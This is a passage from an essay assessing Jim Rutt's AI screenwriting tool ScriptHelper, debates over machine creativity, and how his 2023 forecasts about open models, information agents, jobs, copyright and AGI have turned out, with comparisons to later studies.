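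Rutt's results can't show how much of the improvement came from working in steps and how much came from people editing between them. *Beyond Direct Generation* (Lei, Zong and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Alibaba and Peking University, gives some evidence on the steps alone. More than 20 professional Chinese television screenwriters scored scenes on a 12-point scale without knowing who or what had written them. The test used 32 scenes from four television series. Each model received an outline of the scene, the story so far and character profiles.

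| Writer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Professional screenwriters | 9.75 |
| Two-step system | 8.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one step | 6.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, one step | 6.69 |

On this scale, 6 to 7 means acceptable, 8 good, and 9 to 10 excellent. The two-step system first writes the scene as prose, limited to what an audience could see or hear. For example, it would write that a man stares at a cracked photograph with his jaw tight, rather than that he is consumed by regret. It then converts the prose into a screenplay. Nobody edits the text between the steps.

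Lei and colleagues also trained one model to do the job both ways. It scored 4.63 when it wrote the screenplay directly and 7.08 with the two-step method. Not all of this gain comes from dividing the work, because a separate large model did the conversion in the second step, and the model was trained for the first step on prose that other large models had written. Still, a gain of almost two and a half points is large and supports Rutt's decision to break the job up.

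This doesn't mean an automatic ScriptHelper would now write a good film. The scenes came from existing series, so professional writers had already decided who the characters were and where the story was going. Rutt's program had to invent all that from two sentences and keep the story coherent through a 90-minute film. But the commercial models in the test date from 2025, and current ones may well do better.

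Endings seem to be a particular weakness. *Comparative Study of Large Language Models on Chinese Film Script Continuation* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max and found low scores throughout for how well the scripts ended their stories. It suggests working from an outline as a possible remedy. The scoring was done by a language model, not screenwriters, so this is weaker evidence than the study of television scenes. But Rutt's demonstration had the same trouble after the bodies were found.

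August later considered a prediction that AI would write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help by the end of 2027. He was sceptical, though he admitted he might be protecting his ego or moving the goalposts. He also noted how far the argument had shifted in two years, from whether AI could write a plausible screenplay to whether such a screenplay should be eligible for an Oscar.

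### Does it destroy creativity?

Greenberg told Rutt that people reacted to tools like his in opposite ways. Some saw a boost to human creativity, and a friend of his was making beautiful pictures with AI. Others, mostly artists and writers, saw the "total destruction of creativity", because they think creative work means expressing something genuine of your own.

Rutt answered that such critics think too highly of human creativity, which he said had no "secret sauce". He said that he and the professional writers he knew threw out a lot of material, kept what was good and revised it repeatedly, and that ScriptHelper did much the same, with the model doing some of the rewriting. He went further with Chau, arguing that people mostly remix what they have seen and heard, that language models do more than remix, and that his tentative answer to the question behind the project was that they are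 creative "to a substantial degree".

This is a fair description of how many people write, but it does not quite answer the objection. The critics were talking about whose thoughts and feelings end up on the page, and two drafts can go through the same trial and revision even if only one expresses anything its author cared about. How much the objection applies to ScriptHelper depends on how it is used. A writer who brings a story that matters to them and reworks it at all 40 steps puts far more of themselves into the script than someone who types two sentences and presses the button.

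A screenwriter had made a related point to Greenberg, that an AI has never been to war or given birth. Greenberg thought it had, in a way, more experience to draw on than any one person, because it had read thousands of first-hand accounts. Rutt agreed. He told Chau that a screenwriter hired for a Western may know nothing about riding a horse, while GPT-4 can describe it more or less accurately. This helps with background, but it doesn't determine a particular character's motives.

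Rutt's own results also cast some doubt on his answer of yes. If creativity consists of producing material, choosing from it and revising, the automatic mode tested whether the model could do all three, and by his account the script was bad. Bernoff had a similar result on a smaller task when he asked a model for ten titles for a friend's book. Eight were terrible, and he had to pick out the two good ones, which he would not have thought of himself.

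Software can now do some of the choosing as well. In its more advanced versions, Fabula generates several candidates for an outline or a passage of dialogue, has the model list the strengths and weaknesses of each as an expert editor would, and keeps the best. Mirowski and colleagues report that this produces significantly better stories but takes much longer. They tuned their automatic judge of story quality to human experts' preferences, so the standard still came from people.

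## His forecasts of near-term effects and how they have held up

Rutt expected language models to be the biggest innovation since the personal computer of the late 1970s. He told Greenberg on Clearer Thinking that they were probably bigger than the internet, and invited Greenberg to hold him to the prediction later. His main reason was that people could now direct machines in plain language, without being good at coding. He ranked the internet and the smartphone lower because he thought both followed fairly obviously from the PC.

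He drew the comparison from his own memories. He told Shipper on The Jim Rutt Show that he had bought copy number 254 of VisiCalc, an ancestor of Excel, when it still came in a Ziploc bag. He stayed up all night with it and spent two hours building a model so large that a bug stopped him from saving it. People who bought a PC in 1979 or 1980 hardly knew what it was for, he said, but soon there was something new and practical every week. Generative AI was one of the first things he had felt so strongly about since.

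It is hard to tell how much of this view predates ChatGPT. In April 2023, when excitement was already widespread, Rutt recalled that GPT-2 had seemed to do a little more than parrot text, and that GPT-3 had amazed him although it did not summarise very well. He proposed a GPT-3 research project in 2021, so he was interested early, but that does not show that he already ranked the technology with the PC.

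The early figures support him. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 39 per cent of working-age American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. PCs had reached only about 20 per cent after three years. The comparison is skewed in ChatGPT's favour, though, because PCs were expensive and ChatGPT was free to anyone who already had one. This reliance on the PC is also a problem for Rutt's ranking, because if the internet is a child of the PC, language models seem to be one too. Rutt's answer was that language models move into thought and creativity, which earlier software could not do.

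### The dated forecasts

Rutt made most of his dated forecasts in the Greenberg interview, so the time limits he gave are counted from about 20 April 2023. He made the one about video in his conversation with Tercek, which The Jim Rutt Show published on 13 June 2023.

| Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An open model as good as GPT-4 | October 2023 | About nine months late |
| First examples of information agents | October 2023 | Partly right |
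| A language-model interface on every major search engine | April 2024 | Largely right |
| A fully open model as good as GPT-5 | April to October 2024 | Wrong; GPT-5 itself came out in August 2025 |
| Information agents in general use | April 2025 | Wrong |
| Text-to-video "working great" | June 2026 | Right for short clips |

The search forecast was fairly safe, since Bing already had such an interface. Google began a public trial of AI summaries in May 2023 and gave them to all its American users a year later. Rutt had predicted only an optional interface, so the trial is enough to fulfil that part of the forecast. He had also predicted "good quality", which is more doubtful because Google's summaries included advice to put glue on pizza soon after the full launch.

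He did worse on open models. In February he guessed that they would lag by 12 to 18 months, but in April he cut this to about six months, unless somebody spent $10 billion on a gigantic model. He did not explain the change, but he had been talking to Stability AI, which was promising a model about as good as GPT-3.5 within weeks, and this probably made him more optimistic. Meta's Llama 3.1, which broadly matched GPT-4, appeared in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4. That was within both his February range and Greenberg's range of six months to two years.

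Even Llama 3.1 did not meet Rutt's full definition, because he wanted the training text and training software to be public as well as the weights. His own trials should perhaps have made him more cautious, since he told Tercek on The Jim Rutt Show that the small open models on his PC were "terrible", far worse even than Google's Bard.

The gap has since narrowed. In *AI is Now Smarter than Me*, geohot (2026), a programmer who develops the machine-learning library tinygrad, describes giving several models the first week's assignment from a university course. Only OpenAI's Astra 6.2 passed every hidden test, and its code was a third as long as that of Kimi and GLM, two open Chinese models. But Astra beat Anthropic's closed model Opus in the same way, so this small test does not show a general advantage for closed models.

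Rutt's forecast about video was bolder because, as he admitted, he knew almost nothing about the subject. He reasoned that if such a system worked at all in mid-2023, it would work well in three years. He expected the first market to be very young children, whose standards are low, and did not expect anyone to produce a *Mission Impossible* film this way. By May 2025, Google's Veo 3 could make convincing clips of a few seconds with matching sound. A whole programme is much harder because characters and places must stay the same from shot to shot.

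### Machine-written text and the agents that would filter it

Rutt expected language models to fill the internet with what he called "sludge", as spam had filled inboxes in the mid-1990s once sending an email cost almost nothing. Later in 2023 he told Chau on The Jim Rutt Show that Google searches already turned up many bogus sites that language models seemed to have written. Graphite, a marketing firm, estimated in 2025 that AI was writing about half of new web articles. The estimate depends on detection software, which makes mistakes, but it supports his general point.

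He thought people would defend themselves with information agents, personal programs that would read the internet and summarize it for them. He was advising a group that was building one. He first predicted that within 90 days the most advanced users would refuse to use any online platform that their agent could not connect to. By the time he spoke to Greenberg, he had extended his forecast to six months for the first examples and two years for general use.

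Artifact, a news app from the founders of Instagram, resembled his first examples. It began summarising articles with AI in April 2023, but it covered only news and announced its closure the following January. Such tools were not in general use by April 2025. Newport, in *Why Didn't AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, argues that 2025 failed to become the year of the AI agent.

Personal agents have spread since then. Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents* describes how its writer uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build himself software that connects to his email, messages, Twitter and podcasts. This is close to what Rutt had in mind, but few people would build their own. An easier option is OpenClaw, a free personal agent by an Austrian developer. According to Box of Amazing's *The Agents Are Here. You're Just Not Paying Attention*, it gained 150,000 stars on the code-sharing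 site GitHub within weeks and drew security warnings from Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. Starring a project is more like bookmarking it, so the count doesn't show how many people rely on OpenClaw.

So far, platforms have provided the main defence against sludge. Graphite found that people had written most of the articles in Google's results, even though AI was writing about half of the new ones. Something similar happened with spam, which Rutt himself used as a comparison. Gmail filters mail for all its users, so they don't each need an agent.

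He also predicted that agents would strip out advertisements and so destroy the business model of social media, which he would have welcomed. The platforms could charge for access instead. He calculated that Twitter had been earning about $1 a month per active user and Reddit about 25 cents, so a subscription of $1 or 50 cents would replace the lost income. But these figures are averages over all users, most of whom would probably pay nothing. The heavy users who would pay are also likely to be worth more to advertisers than the average user.

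In mid-2023 Reddit set prices for access by outside apps. Christian Selig, who made the popular Reddit app Apollo, estimated that he would have to pay about $2.50 per user per month, five times Rutt's figure, and he closed the app. Rutt had assumed that platforms would sell access cheaply, but platforms that depend on advertising have good reason not to.

Advertising did not disappear. Meta's advertising revenue grew from $114 billion in 2022 to $161 billion in 2024. IBM's podcast episode *The new AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI has confirmed plans for advertisements in ChatGPT. An agent that depends on advertisers is unlikely to block all advertisements for its user.

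### Customer service

Rutt's forecast for customer service came from a bad experience with American Express, which had failed to solve an unusual problem and broken his online login. He and his wife agreed, without testing it, that GPT-4 would have handled the problem flawlessly. He predicted that customers would "fairly quickly" stop having to deal with incompetent staff. GPT-4 might well have understood the problem better than the staff did, but fixing it would also have required access to the company's systems and permission to change his account.

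The payments company Klarna tried something close to what he described. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive said that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered, and Klarna began hiring people again. Newport is also sceptical of bigger claims. He disputes an article by Sal Khan, founder of the online teaching organisation Khan Academy, who reported being told that AI agents could replace 80 per cent of one company's call-centre staff. That was an opinion about what the agents could do, and it doesn't show that they had done the work.

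### Screenwriters and programmers

Rutt discussed jobs most fully with Tercek, during the writers' strike. He said that if ScriptHelper tripled a screenwriter's output, as he thought GPT was doing for programmers, there might be work for only a third as many writers. The world could probably use three times as much software, he said, but films and series cost too much to make three times as many. He still expected people to remain in the loop "for quite a while", perhaps for decades.

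As historical evidence, he said that about 70 per cent of Americans worked in growing, distributing or processing food in 1870, compared with 1.5 per cent today, and that General Motors had gone from 500,000 employees to 50,000 while making more cars. The long-term trend is real, but the figures are unreliable. The 1.5 per cent can't include everyone who distributes and processes food, and General Motors reported about 163,000 employees at the end of 2023.

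Tercek thought the savings might go into faster production instead. He also said the Writers Guild had asked the studios not to train AI on its members' scripts and to let writers decide when to use AI. Its most contentious demand concerned rewrites. A producer could have ChatGPT write a bad script, then hire a writer to fix it for a quarter of the fee for an original script.

The strike ended in September 2023 with a contract that largely closed this loophole. AI-generated text does not count as literary material, so a studio cannot use it to reduce a writer's pay or credit. Studios must tell writers when material they give them is AI-generated, and they cannot require writers to use AI. Writers need the company's consent to use it. The contract also set a minimum number of writers for many series, which makes it harder for studios to cut jobs as soon as writers become more productive.

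The guild counted 42 per cent fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the one before. This drop is not good evidence for Rutt's forecast, because the strike stopped work for months and the streaming companies were already making the cuts Tercek had described in the interview.

The contract left the question of training open. Rutt said he would bet real money that copyright would not prevent it. He argued that copyright protects a particular work, while each text in the training data only slightly changes a model's billions of numbers. He thought a court could dismiss such a case without considering fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. He also approved of Japan's position, as he understood it, that developers may train even on illegally obtained works. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic's training on books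 was fair use, but he did not excuse the pirated copies it had kept. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion. Rutt was right about training in this case, but not about the legal reasoning or the illegal sources.

His threefold figure for programmers, equivalent to a 67 per cent saving in time, was an impression, and the best early test contradicts it. In 2025 the research group METR reported a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 real tasks on software they knew well. METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI on. The developers expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time and afterwards believed it had saved them 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with it.

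Rutt could still be right about some programmers, because the developers in the trial already knew their code thoroughly, and AI probably helps more with a short program in an unfamiliar area. But people can be wrong even about whether a tool made them faster, so a general impression that it triples their speed is poor evidence. METR tried again with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that developers from the first trial were about 18 per cent faster with AI, though the margin of error included no gain. By then many developers refused to do some tasks without AI, which probably lowered the measured gain.

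Results also vary widely. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, cites a warning from Laura Tacho, who studies how companies use AI, that no experience with it is typical. It often strengthens an organisation's existing practices, good or bad. In some places the change is now very large. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, reports that an AI tool lands 65 per cent of that team's product engineering code changes, though this figure doesn't measure how much more work gets done. Geohot had one model direct several others to build a server, and found that the server performed better than anything he could have written in the same time. A threefold gain no longer seems exaggerated for a job like that.

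### Open models and other risks

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Rutt told Greenberg that the letter was "like a mouse pissing on the blade of a bulldozer". No leading laboratory paused, so he was right about its immediate effect. He was still against such limits in October 2025, when he discussed a ban on the race to superintelligence with Nate Soares, who argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Rutt tentatively thought the proposed treaty was a mistake (*Nate Soares on Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*).

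Part of his case for open models was political. He feared that AI would speed up the existing economic system, which he called Game A and believed was destroying the natural world. But he thought AI could also help people at the edges of that system, provided they had models that large companies did not control. He pointed out that new technology had favoured outsiders before, when PCs destroyed nearly every older computer company except IBM.

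His own experiments gave him reasons to worry about this. In one, which he called "an eye-opener", he had GPT-4 write speeches and position papers for an invented American party that would slavishly follow the Chinese Communist Party. He thought they were better than an average political staffer's work, and that one person with $5,000 a month could run such an operation. His work on ScriptHelper had also shown him how closely a model could copy a style, so he argued, against Chau, that one person could now fill a convincing imitation of a newspaper with lies. Both examples support Greenberg's concern about misuse, yet Rutt continued to favour open models.

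He also expected personalised campaign material for swing voters in the 2024 election, and said he knew that one of the two main parties was working on it. Campaigns do not publish how they write their messages, so it is difficult to say how much personalised material they used.

Rutt gave Greenberg a list of six risks. He took seriously the idea that an AI might design ever smarter successors and take over the world, and he wanted the American government to fund much more research on it, but he saw no risk of this from language models directly. He was more worried about police states built on facial recognition, and about people losing the ability to make decisions that they leave to machines, much as some can no longer read a map. He also ranked "levels of simulation" high, meaning that people would deal with each other less and less directly, and he recognised that his own information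 agents would add another layer. He gave the least weight to Forrest Landry's idea that computers would gradually take over the land and resources people need.

### The road to AGI

In 2023 Rutt thought the consensus was that AGI was perhaps 20 years away, though he knew some people said five. He doubted that larger language models would reach it. He estimated that each new generation needed about eight times the resources to be roughly twice as capable, which could not go on for long. He also thought there was a limit to what a model could learn from correlations between words, so he put his hopes in combining it with other software.

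He had not changed his mind by early 2025. He told Bernoff on The Jim Rutt Show that transformers, deep learning and reinforcement learning were "probably not the golden road" to AGI, by which he meant something that could also fold laundry and walk the dog. This was a view about how the technology works, and he did not connect it with his own tests. But he seemed less sure how long people would remain in the loop. In 2023 he had said "decades"; now he said "so far", and added that things were moving too fast for him to make many predictions. This may be because a better, paid version of ChatGPT had impressed him, though he did not give that as the reason.

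Expert opinion has swung back and forth since then. According to Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, OpenAI's first reasoning models led many people in early 2025 to expect AGI soon, but forecasts shifted to later dates in the second half of the year. A few months later, he found that opinion had reversed again as evidence of faster progress accumulated. He thought some of that evidence was weaker than it looked, and that models still struggled with complicated real-world tasks.

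By late 2026 Rutt's view looked less likely to be right. Developers had made much of the progress with the methods he named, including reinforcement learning, so his view can't be defended as a doubt only about the language models of 2023. Success at mathematics and programming doesn't settle whether a robot can do the laundry and walk the dog, which is a separate test. Geohot had also expected these methods to reach a limit, because he thought mediocre training data must produce a mediocre model. In November 2026 he called that reasoning "dumb", after the newest models had beaten him at several kinds of programming. Rutt had died in May, before those models came out.
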